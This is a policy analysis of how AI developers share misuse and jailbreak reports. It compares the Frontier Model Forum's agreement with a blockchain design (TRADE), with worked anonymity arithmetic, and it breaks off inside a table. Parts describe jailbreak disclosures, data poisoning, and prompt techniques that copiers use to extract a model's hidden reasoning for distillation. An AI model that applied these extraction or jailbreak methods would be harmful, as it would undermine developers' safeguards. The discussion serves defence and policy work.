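### Which problems a blockchain could solve

A blockchain can reduce members' dependence on whoever keeps the records, but this was only one of the problems in these two systems.

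| Problem | Where it arose | Would a blockchain help? |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the operator | TradeLens | Partly, because rivals can keep and check the records, but the owner still controls the business |
| Unspecified security concerns | AIS | Unclear, and extra copies of the data could make them worse |
| Indicators of poor quality or without context | AIS | No |
| Cost of connecting and preparing data | Both | No, and running the ledger adds work |
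| Too little benefit for members | Both | Only if it comes with a reward that members want |
| Dependence on one large contributor | AIS | No |

TradeLens had a blockchain from the start, but rivals still stayed away while they objected to its ownership. A shared ledger would make it difficult for CISA to secretly alter or delete indicators in AIS, which never had a blockchain, but that risk was not among the problems reported in the audits. Threshold opening would do more than a ledger to help a company that feared CISA would reveal its name.

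Rewards could help with free riding, but they could also favor volume over usefulness. If AIS had awarded TRADE's karma for each indicator, the platform that joined in 2024 would have earned more than all the other members put together, and a hospital would still have had to find the few indicators it could use. A network could reward useful reports instead, but somebody would have to judge which ones were useful, and an ordinary database could record the rewards.

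### How far this applies to AI developers

TradeLens is weak evidence about whether an AI developer would share an embarrassing report under an alias. The shipping companies that used it had an obvious reason to exchange data, because they were handling the same containers. They also shared data under their own names, and most of the records were routine.

AI developers might also find it easier to start sharing. TradeLens needed most of the large carriers to join, because its customers used several of them and wanted to see all their cargo in one place. Two AI developers could help each other find a group that writes phishing emails even if the other four refused to join.

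The problems with AIS may also be less severe for misuse reports. AIS members received millions of short records that software had to sort. Six AI developers might exchange a few reports a week, which analysts could read in full, and a description of how a group works would supply the context that AIS indicators often lacked. But six members make a much smaller anonymity set than 105, and a network of six could lose much of its value if its largest contributor left.

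In June 2026 a US executive order proposed a federal clearing house for AI cybersecurity, which would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, opposes the plan and cites AIS's loss of participants as evidence that government clearing houses don't provide timely, useful information. AIS shows that members will abandon a feed they can't use. But an industry body could also send out poor indicators, and TradeLens, which was privately owned, also failed to offer enough of its members something they would pay for.

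## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among six AI developers

Six AI developers already have a private channel for threat reports, and none of the public documents about it mentions aliases or a blockchain. They run it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models.

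To arrange the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's staff spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the meantime, the Forum took the easier step of helping to notify researchers at the other companies about material that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards), and OpenAI had published reports on misuse of its models. Both companies had put their names to this material, so there was no contributor's identity to protect.

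### What the members may share

A report has to fit one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws.** These include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats.** These are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share details of suspected attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
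- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The developer that banned forty accounts for writing phishing emails might not be able to use this channel. The group had ordinary accounts, so it may not have gained unauthorised access, and phishing may not be harmful enough to count as a capability of concern. If the group had used a jailbreak to write the emails, the developer could share the jailbreak. Most of the episodes of model misbehaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating in September 2026 had caused no known harm, and the categories would cover them only if they revealed a flaw or a dangerous ability.

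The Forum defends this narrow scope in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It argues that a short list of risks brings together the teams that work on them and gives those teams information they can use. This is a reasonable answer to the trouble AIS members had finding usable indicators, but it leaves developers with no channel for sharing some useful reports.

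### What recipients may do with a report

Recipients may use what they learn in nine ways:

| Permitted use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving detection and building profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Creating training data to fix known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Preparing plans for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Designing safety tests and attempts to break a model |
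| Safeguards | Defending against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Studying how to develop and test models responsibly |
| Safety guidance | Writing internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Detecting odd behaviour, intruders and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems |

Most of the descriptions repeat that the use must serve safety or security. A sales team that told customers about a rival's jailbreak would clearly break the rules. Other cases would be harder to judge. Suppose one developer warns the others that its unreleased model can find software flaws without human help. A researcher at a rival is allowed to read the warning to prepare safety tests, but can't forget it when the company decides what to build next.

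### What the Forum has disclosed about results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its first progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could come from either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. The May brief adds that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but doesn't describe any of them.

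Much else about the channel isn't public:

- how many reports the members have shared
- what format they use
- whether recipients learn which company contributed a report
- what happens to a company that misuses one

*FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's standing page on the agreement, lists just three documents: the announcement, the progress report and the May brief. So the only evidence that the channel works comes from the Forum, which runs it.

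Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many reports members shared each year without revealing their contents. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by two researchers who test models for jailbreaks (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), asks the members to use the channel heavily and to disclose how much they use it. Auditors' counts revealed the decline of AIS, but if the six developers stopped sharing, outsiders might not find out for years.

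### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief mostly covers three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that makes its model help with cyberattacks, and that someone has already used it to shut down a hospital's network.

Telling the other five developers how the jailbreak works is information sharing, which is voluntary, ongoing and reciprocal. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government authority of a serious event, usually because a law requires it within a set period. Incident response means containing the damage, which here would include blocking the jailbreak, closing the attacker's accounts and perhaps bringing in outside investigators. Receiving a report doesn't give a government the staff to respond to it.

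The Forum wants to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting. It argues that companies will share less if joining a sharing network exposes them to reporting duties. It also thinks voluntary channels suit near misses, false alarms and early warning signs better than mandatory ones, because a law covering all of these would produce too many reports for anyone to read. The Forum's own role is limited to sharing. It describes itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" in slides for a workshop that NIST held two days after the brief appeared. The slides have the same title as the brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

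The argument about incentives is plausible, although it also suits companies that would like fewer duties. It is strongest when applied to sharing itself. If the attack on the hospital meets the legal definition of an incident, the developer should have to report it whether or not it warns its rivals. The recipients' position is less clear. A rival that tries the jailbreak on its own model and succeeds has learned of a serious flaw it might otherwise have missed. If that knowledge created a duty to report, the rival might prefer not to receive the warning.

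### Sharing to stop rivals copying their models

The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distill their own models to make a small, cheap "student" that performs nearly as well as a large "teacher". The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

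Many copiers want the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers usually hide the full version, so a copier has to write prompts that get the model to reveal its reasoning. It might send thousands of hard science problems and ask for the working as well as the answer. It might also supply a draft solution for the model to criticise, or ask the model to mark another system's work and explain its marking scheme. The copier then trains its own model on the results.

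Each of these requests can also be innocent, since a teacher might ask a model to mark essays and explain the marks. So copying is hard to spot from one company's records. Two developers that compared their records could probably spot it more easily, for example if accounts sending both of them the same unusual prompts also used the same payment details.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. They still withheld some information because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to share, according to a summary of the report by ICLE, a law and economics research group.

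The Forum gives a safety reason for this work, which is that a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student openly, anyone can misuse it. The companies also have a commercial reason, because they lose customers to cheap copies. They lose little by sharing, since a developer whose model was copied looks like a victim rather than a company with poor security. All three had already discussed distillation publicly in February 2026, in documents cited in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress by the Forum's executive director (Meserole, 2026). The US government was also on their side. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the White House issued a memorandum about Chinese distillation that April and a House committee advanced a bill against it.

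The agreement shows that fierce competitors will share threat information when they face a common adversary and sharing doesn't embarrass them. It is weak evidence that any of these developers would admit that its own model had helped an attacker for three weeks.

It is also unclear how much the sharing achieved. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that US developers were still warning the authorities about distillation in September 2026. Direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but copiers can also buy conversations with the models from third parties. A shared list of suspicious accounts would do little to stop this, because the people who held the conversations could be ordinary customers.

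### When Amazon found a flaw in Anthropic's model

Two months after Bloomberg's report, a flaw in one member's model did that company serious harm. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with added safeguards against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic promptly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day. The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

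At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could produce the same results. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

Neither account mentions the Forum's channel, so it is unclear whether anyone used it. Sharing networks usually protect the contributor, but in this episode the contributor was Amazon, which had little to lose. Anthropic, whose model was flawed, suffered the consequences. An alias for Amazon would not have helped Anthropic, and a report about a jailbreak in Fable 5 can't easily leave out whose model it is.

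The nine permitted uses probably wouldn't have helped either, because they restrict what recipients do with other companies' information, and Amazon had found this jailbreak itself. None of the accounts suggests that the law required Jassy to say anything, so a reporting duty did not cause the trouble. Keeping sharing and reporting legally separate is therefore not enough to reassure a developer that a rival's discovery will stay among engineers. Members may have become more cautious since then, but there is no public evidence either way.

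### The agreement compared with TRADE

The five questions from the first section give the following results for IBM's two-blockchain design and for the Forum:

| Question | TRADE | The Forum's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hidden from whom? | Members use aliases with one another, and registrars know their names | The public can't see who shared what; whether members can is not public |
| Who can open an identity? | Registrars, who are supposed to vote first | No public rule, and no need for one if members see names |
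| What stops false reports and free riding? | Ratings and karma | No public rule, but members deal with each other repeatedly |
| What limits use after reading? | Terms that a contributor can attach | Nine permitted uses, with unknown penalties |
| What must members trust? | Registrars, software and whoever runs the computers | The other five companies, the Forum and its systems |

The six developers use a signed agreement and a short list of members for most of what TRADE does with smart contracts. They already know who the other members are, so they need no badges. The agreement settles who may read reports, so nobody has to run a program to check each request.

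A contract also makes it easier to act on a leak. If a journalist publishes a report that one developer sent to the other five, the contributor knows who the five suspects are and how to reach them, and doesn't have to persuade any registrars before acting. As with TRADE, the contributor would still have to work out which of them was responsible, and a company that quietly used a report to improve its product might never be caught.

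False reports are probably a smaller problem for the Forum than for a network of strangers. A recipient can often check a jailbreak by trying it on its own model. This won't work for a jailbreak that affects only the contributor's model, or for a claim that certain customers are attackers, but a company that sent false reports under its own name would soon lose the others' trust. Free riding is harder to rule out because the Forum calls the agreement voluntary and has not published a minimum contribution, though the other five developers would presumably notice a free rider if reports carry contributors' names.

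Even if the Forum removes members' names, six members make a very small anonymity set. The Forum hasn't published its rules for personal information, so the privacy of users and other people in the data depends on what each company chooses to leave out. Detection methods are safer from attackers when shared among six developers than on a ledger with hundreds of readers, but the other five developers may learn them.

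### A small club and the people outside it

The main argument for this kind of arrangement comes from Meserole, who told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions, and that channels should focus on information people can act on rather than on volume. He runs one of the existing channels, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his point about speed is sound. Once lawyers have agreed what their companies may share, an engineer who finds a dangerous jailbreak could send it to five known colleagues the same morning. Engineers are also likely to be franker with people they have worked with, and they can ask follow-up questions that an anonymous report would leave unanswered.

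The drawback is that attackers can use models from companies that aren't in the group. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not a member. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed the company evidence of a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. The evidence included signs that its model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Had a Forum member found the same flaw, the agreement as it stood would have let it warn the other five members but not the company that needed to fix the problem. (The member could still have emailed SpaceXAI, as Barton-Cooper did.)

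Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws, can't join either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one of them helped to find tens to hundreds of such general-purpose jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers who sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The first developer could pass the warning through the Forum, but the researcher couldn't tell whether it had.

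Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would take reports from anyone, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks were reported to it and how long each developer took to fix them. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988. The clearing house would give outsiders a check on the developers, and its reports could still be shared through the Forum's private channel. Developers might resist publication of the figures because the slowest would look bad.

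### Plans to extend the channel

The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers. It also planned new channels with governments where needed, and wanted to distribute safety tools that were too sensitive to publish. In May it described the expansion as work in progress. Its *Publications* page lists no later update on the agreement, and the Forum has not publicly named a seventh participant.

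Each new participant would make the channel more useful but weaken the informal safeguards. Twenty developers would offer a larger anonymity set than six, but they would know each other less well, and any of nineteen recipients could be the source of a leak. Adding a government would be a bigger change, because a member that shares a flaw with five competitors risks embarrassment, while a government can take a model off the market within days, as Anthropic's experience in June shows. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies, but this wouldn't settle what the agencies themselves might do with it.

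Since June, the Forum's most relevant work has been on how to describe a jailbreak's severity. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic observed that developers and governments had no agreed way to do this, and published a framework with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In November 2026 the Forum released a version for the whole industry. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the Forum's framework to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

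A common scale could make shared reports more useful, because a developer that received ten jailbreak reports could see at once which jailbreak to fix first. It might also have given Amazon, Anthropic and the White House a more precise basis for their argument in June. But the Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Its announcement includes statements of support from all six members except Meta.

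Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a separate body to set safety standards, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel its members. Similar powers would make the new body's members more accountable than anything the Forum has made public. The three companies have not said publicly whether the new body would handle threat reports.

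## One misuse report passed through the blockchain design

The Forum's six members could instead share reports through a network like TRADE, with aliases, access policies and registrars. The example below follows one illustrative report through such a network to show what this would protect. The report is based partly on a romance scam in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

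In the real case, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, a business that had connected its own software to OpenAI's models. The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where the scammers pressed them for larger and larger payments. OpenAI published the case under its own name. Suppose Developer A finds a similar scam but would rather stay anonymous.

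| Field | Developer A's report (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Accounts | 23 chat accounts and one API customer, with email addresses and payment details |
| Dates | First active on 2 September, banned on 14 October |
| Outside traces | The fake agency's website, six Telegram names and two bank accounts |
| Prompts | Requests in Chinese for flirtatious messages in Indonesian, and one request for help connecting a chatbot to A's API |
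| Model's replies | Eight messages to victims and one refusal |
| Product | A voice model that read some of the messages aloud |
| Detection signal | Each evening the accounts asked for a table of victims with an amount to take from each |

The numbers, dates and voice model are invented, but most of the other details have parallels in OpenAI's case. The scammers in that case asked ChatGPT for help connecting to OpenAI's API. They also asked for daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end.

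### What each party learns

Suppose an outside company runs the TAXII server, the registrars run the identity blockchain, and the six developers run the activity blockchain. Developer B wants to read the report using a temporary key, K.

| Step | Contributor (A) | Recipients | Registrars | Server operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uploads the report and publishes an entry under a temporary key | Nothing new | The time, the keywords, the access policy and the server's address | Nothing | The whole report, and the network address it came from |
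| B requests a badge under its real name | Nothing | B learns that it qualifies | That K belongs to B | Nothing |
| B uses K to get a token | That K may read the report | The other developers can see K's token on the ledger | That K's badge is in use | Nothing |
| B downloads the report | Nothing | B learns the contents | Nothing | That K downloaded it, when, and from which network address |
| B searches its own accounts and finds nine matches | Nothing, unless B tells the network | B learns that the scammers are its customers too | Nothing | Nothing |

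The server's operator learns the most. Encrypting the report would hide the contents from it, but not where the upload came from.

The registrars are supposed to know names but not activity. But the activity blockchain has to look up B's badge on the identity blockchain before it issues a token, so a registrar that watches these lookups can tell when B is reading something.

The access policy achieves very little in a network this small. All six members satisfy the policy "AI developer", so it excludes nobody. The policy "AI developer that sells a voice model" might admit only A and B. A would then know who had read its report, and the other four would know that the report concerned a voice model.

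### The arithmetic of six suspects

Before reading the report, an outsider has no reason to suspect one developer more than another, so each has a probability of 1/6. Two clues change these probabilities.

The first clue is the voice model. Say A and B both sell one, and the outsider puts the chance that a report from either would involve it at 100%. The other four developers are still testing theirs with a few customers, so the outsider puts that chance at 10% for each of them. The second clue is the date. On 14 October, many of A's users complained online about sudden bans. The outsider thinks a report from A would have an 80% chance of containing a date that fits those complaints, compared with 20% for a report from any other developer.

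If the clues are independent, the outsider can multiply each developer's numbers together and divide each product by the sum of all the products. The starting probability of 1/6 cancels out because it is the same for every developer.

| Developer | Voice model | Date | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 19% |
| C, D, E and F, each | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% |

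The products add up to 0.8 + 0.2 + 4 × 0.02 = 1.08, so the largest, 0.8, is about 74% of the total. B can rule itself out, so it removes its own 0.2 from the total and gets 0.8/0.88, or about 91%.

More members would help a lot. In a network of 120 with the same proportions, 20 members would fit the clues as well as A does, 20 as well as B and 80 as badly as the rest. The total would be 20 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.02 = 21.6, so each of the 20 best-fitting members would have a 0.8/21.6, or about 3.7%, chance of being the author. The outsider would still be 74% sure that the author was among those 20, but would have no way to choose between them.

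The extra members have to be plausible authors, though. If the network grew to 120 by admitting 114 hospitals, nobody would suspect a hospital of having banned users of a voice model. The probability that A wrote the report would stay at 74%, and many more members would be able to read it.

### The model's replies as a signature

The eight messages to victims are probably a stronger clue than the voice model or the date, because language models have recognisable writing styles. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models and trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the texts. A rival could build a similar classifier by prompting its competitors'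 public models.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with eight model families and a simpler classifier. The classifier identified the family from the original text about 81% of the time. The researchers then had a model paraphrase every response and stripped out the formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56%, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

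A model's family is usually enough to identify its developer. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier identified the right family from a single output 80.4% of the time, but the exact model only 49.6% of the time. The lower accuracy for exact models would do little to protect A's anonymity, because every model in the family is A's.

Suppose A paraphrases its eight messages as thoroughly as Modarres and colleagues did, and a classifier still attributes them to A. If the classifier is wrong 44% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other seven families, each gets about 6%. The classifier is therefore about nine times as likely to pick A if A's model wrote the messages as if a particular rival's model did. Multiplying A's 0.8 by nine gives 7.2, so A's share becomes 7.2/(7.2 + 0.2 + 0.08), or about 96%.

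That figure is probably too high for a real scam. Modarres and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply on tasks that left the model little freedom, and a scammer's instructions may leave very little. The quoted messages also may not come from A's model, since OpenAI notes that attackers sometimes use several models at different stages of an operation. But A gains almost nothing by including the replies, so it should leave them out.

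### The analysts' writing, and the cost of an alias

The vocabulary A's analysts habitually use could also identify A. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives attackers labels such as GTG-20006, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". OpenAI divides scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. An unsigned report that used either vocabulary would identify its source almost as clearly as a signature. These public reports also give rivals plenty of text to compare with an anonymous submission.

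Language models make such comparisons cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. These users had made no effort to hide, so someone careful would be harder to identify. The experiment also tested people rather than companies, but a search among six companies has far fewer candidates than a search of the whole internet.

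The same research suggests that victims and other people in the data could also be identified. Anthropic had released partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of these interviews and judged that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists. Similarly, deleting a victim's name from a chat about his job, his town and his divorce may not prevent someone from identifying him.

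Before sharing its report, A could test whether the writing style reveals who wrote it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that guesses a text's author by combining measurements of writing style with a language model's reasoning. Using that reasoning to guide a rewrite made authors harder to identify while keeping the meaning. This could disguise an analyst's style, but the rewritten report would still mention a voice model.

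An alias makes each clue more dangerous because it lets outsiders combine clues from different reports. Suppose A publishes all its reports as Member 17, and each contains one weak clue that is twice as likely to come from A as from any particular rival. After one report, an outsider would see a 2/7 (29%) chance that A was the source. That would rise to 32/37 (86%) after five reports and over 99% after ten. Even in a network of 120 members, it would reach about 90% after ten reports.

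Identifying Member 17 would link A to all ten reports, including any that A found embarrassing. Using a fresh key for each report would keep A at 29% each time, but A would lose the alias's reputation. Readers might still connect the keys by comparing the reports. When Lermen and colleagues matched people's profiles across two collections of text, their method found up to 68% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

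### What redaction costs

A can remove whatever gives it away, but a recipient needs some of the same details to find the scammers.

| Field | What a recipient can do with it | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Website, Telegram names and bank accounts | Search its users' conversations for them | Little about A, because A's rivals could have found them too |
| Email addresses and payment details | Search its list of customers | Personal data, including that of anyone A banned by mistake |
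| Dates | Decide which weeks of records to search | A, if its users complained about bans at the time |
| Prompts | Look for similar requests | A's name or products, and the words of a user |
| Model's replies | Recognise the same scam messages elsewhere | Which company's model wrote them |
| Product | Check its own voice model first | That A is one of the few companies that sell one |
| Detection signal | Find accounts that have changed their email and payment details | How A catches scammers, or who tipped it off |

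The last entry can involve an outsider. Anthropic, for example, learns of some misuse from "intelligence partners", according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. If A has such a partner, the report could expose the partner as well as A.

A's anonymity depends on which clues remain. With neither clue, the probability that A is the source returns to 17%. It is 42% with the voice model alone, 44% with the date alone, and 74% with both.

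If A removes the dates, the replies, the product and the detection signal, B can still search for the website and the Telegram names. But B won't think to check its voice model, and it will miss any scammers who have opened accounts with new details. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) suggests that the context around an indicator is often as important as the indicator itself, but in A's report the context is also the risky part.

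If A uploads the report on 15 October, the upload date suggests the same thing as the date A removed. If A waits a month instead, the scammers will probably have a new website by then.

Redaction may therefore leave only material that rivals could find for themselves. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) describes a related problem among companies that both cooperate and compete. Many are reluctant to share what they discover first-hand, and mostly collect less significant information from others.

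Releasing the report in two stages would be a better compromise. A could give everyone the website, the Telegram names and the bank accounts on the first day. If B found nine matches, it could ask for the detection signal. Only developers that had the same scammers would learn A's method, but B would have to reveal, at least to A's alias, that it had them too.

### A false report from a rival

Suppose Developer F wants to hurt B. F publishes an anonymous report that describes a real scam but falsely adds that everyone who pays through a certain reseller in Jakarta works for the scammers. In fact, 300 of B's ordinary customers use that reseller, and B bans them overnight.

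Antivirus companies have faced a similar problem. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab described an experiment in which it told VirusTotal, a service that passes information on suspicious files to security companies, that it considered ten harmless files malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had flagged all ten, according to Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals*. Two former employees told Reuters in 2015 that Kaspersky had gone on to secretly sabotage competitors by adding bad code to common files and submitting them anonymously. Kaspersky strongly denied this and said it had been a victim of such an attack itself.

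The companies flagged clean files even with little deception. The chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent a testing laboratory some slightly modified clean files and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and within a week half of all the products did.

The doctored files caused trouble for antivirus companies and their customers. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software quarantined harmless printer code, and customers called to complain. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, took about six hours to work out that somebody had doctored a similar file. His team later found thousands more. He told his staff not to look for the culprit, and none of the affected companies identified one. At AVG, waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for four years and stopped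 after the company installed filters and improved its detection.

The antivirus companies limited the damage by checking what they received, which suggests that B should check the records of the 300 customers before it bans them. The companies had no registrars, so their experience doesn't show that unmasking would have failed.

If B takes F's key to the registrars, they might have to unmask F to decide whether it should be unmasked. B can show that its customers are innocent, but an honest contributor could have been wrong about the reseller, as A was when it banned a student by mistake. To tell sabotage from a mistake, the registrars need to see the contributor's records, which they can't inspect without knowing that F wrote the report.

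They could reduce this problem by messaging the key's owner to ask for evidence, with the names of users removed. If the owner ignored them or sent something implausible, they could vote to reveal the owner's name. An independent investigator could examine the evidence so F's rivals wouldn't see it.

In TRADE, the design by Allouche and colleagues, the registrars may also have trouble tracing F. They can trace a reader's temporary key to a company through its badge request, but a contributor doesn't need a badge to publish. If F published with a temporary key it had never used to request a badge, the published procedure doesn't specify how the registrars would connect that key to F. The network would need a rule that members register every key before publishing with it.

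Punishing F would be difficult even if F were named. Expelling F would reduce the network from six contributors to five, and the other five might hesitate to do that if F's reports were usually good.

All of this would take days, but Anthropic describes an intruder who turned one stolen developer token into full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A true report might concern an attack like that, so B can't wait for a vote. It could first take easily reversed steps, such as limiting the suspicious accounts or asking their holders to verify their identity, and ban the accounts only after checking its own records. The registrars could then take a week to decide who was to blame without leaving 300 customers locked out.

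### Who could serve as a registrar

Registrars would learn every member's name and decide when to reveal it. Allouche and colleagues suggest giving this role to organisations such as US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, or an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), an industry group that distributes threat reports within one sector. They add that a registrar confirms the facts in a member's profile but doesn't vouch for the member. AI developers have three main options for a registrar.

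**Rival developers** could do the job quickly and cheaply, since they have the expertise to judge a report about jailbreaks or scams. But A would have to give its identity to the companies it wants to hide from. In the dispute over the reseller, B would be the accuser and F the accused, so at least two of the six developers would have to stand aside.

**An industry body.** The Frontier Model Forum already knows all six members and has lawyers who understand their concerns. Its members also fund it, so an outsider might doubt that it would expose one of them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a dedicated organisation, such as an ISAC for AI, and suggests it explore membership fees, tiered access and decision-making rules. A body with many paying members would depend less on any one of them, but nobody has yet set one up for frontier developers.

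**A government.** A government agency could investigate a false report properly and wouldn't be competing with the members. The US government has several plans but no obvious candidate:

- Its AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the plan covers critical infrastructure that uses AI and not the companies that develop frontier models, and recommends including them.
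- In February 2026 a CISA official said that talks about the centre were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).
- In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share software vulnerabilities that AI systems had found, as Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. This doesn't obviously cover a romance scam.
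- Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA, the agency with the most experience of running such a service, was missing from the new group.

A developer might also hesitate to give its name to a government that can restrict its products, as Anthropic's experience in June showed. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the proposed federal clearing house a way to expand state control over AI. A company could doubt this strong claim about the government's motives and still worry about what officials would do with a list of developers whose models had failed.

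A mixed panel would probably work best. Suppose there are seven registrars, and threshold cryptography requires five of them to cooperate to reveal a member's identity. If the developers, the industry body and any one government hold at most two seats each, none of them can reveal an identity alone or block the others from doing so, since blocking takes three registrars. Any remaining seats could go to a university or an auditor. The panel would be slower than a single registrar, but B will already have protected its customers by the time the panel acts.

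### Many countries and no common operator

Six American companies with a contract and a shared office have little use for a ledger. The case for a ledger is strongest in a much larger network whose members can't agree on who should run it.

A group of 120 developers and hosting companies in the United States, Europe, China, India and the Gulf would have a reason to cooperate, because a scam group that loses its accounts in California can move to a company in Singapore the same day. But the American members wouldn't upload reports to a server in Shanghai, nor would the Chinese members use one in Virginia. Allouche and colleagues designed TRADE as an open network of this kind, which any interested organisation could join. A group of 120 would also provide a larger anonymity set than six developers can.

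With a ledger, each region could run some of the computers. If five regions ran two computers each and more than two thirds of the computers had to agree, the network could lose both computers in one region and carry on with the other eight. No region could delete a report or secretly change the list of members.

An ordinary server could provide much of this if auditors from several countries inspected it.

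| What the members want | Could an audited central server provide it? |
|---|---|
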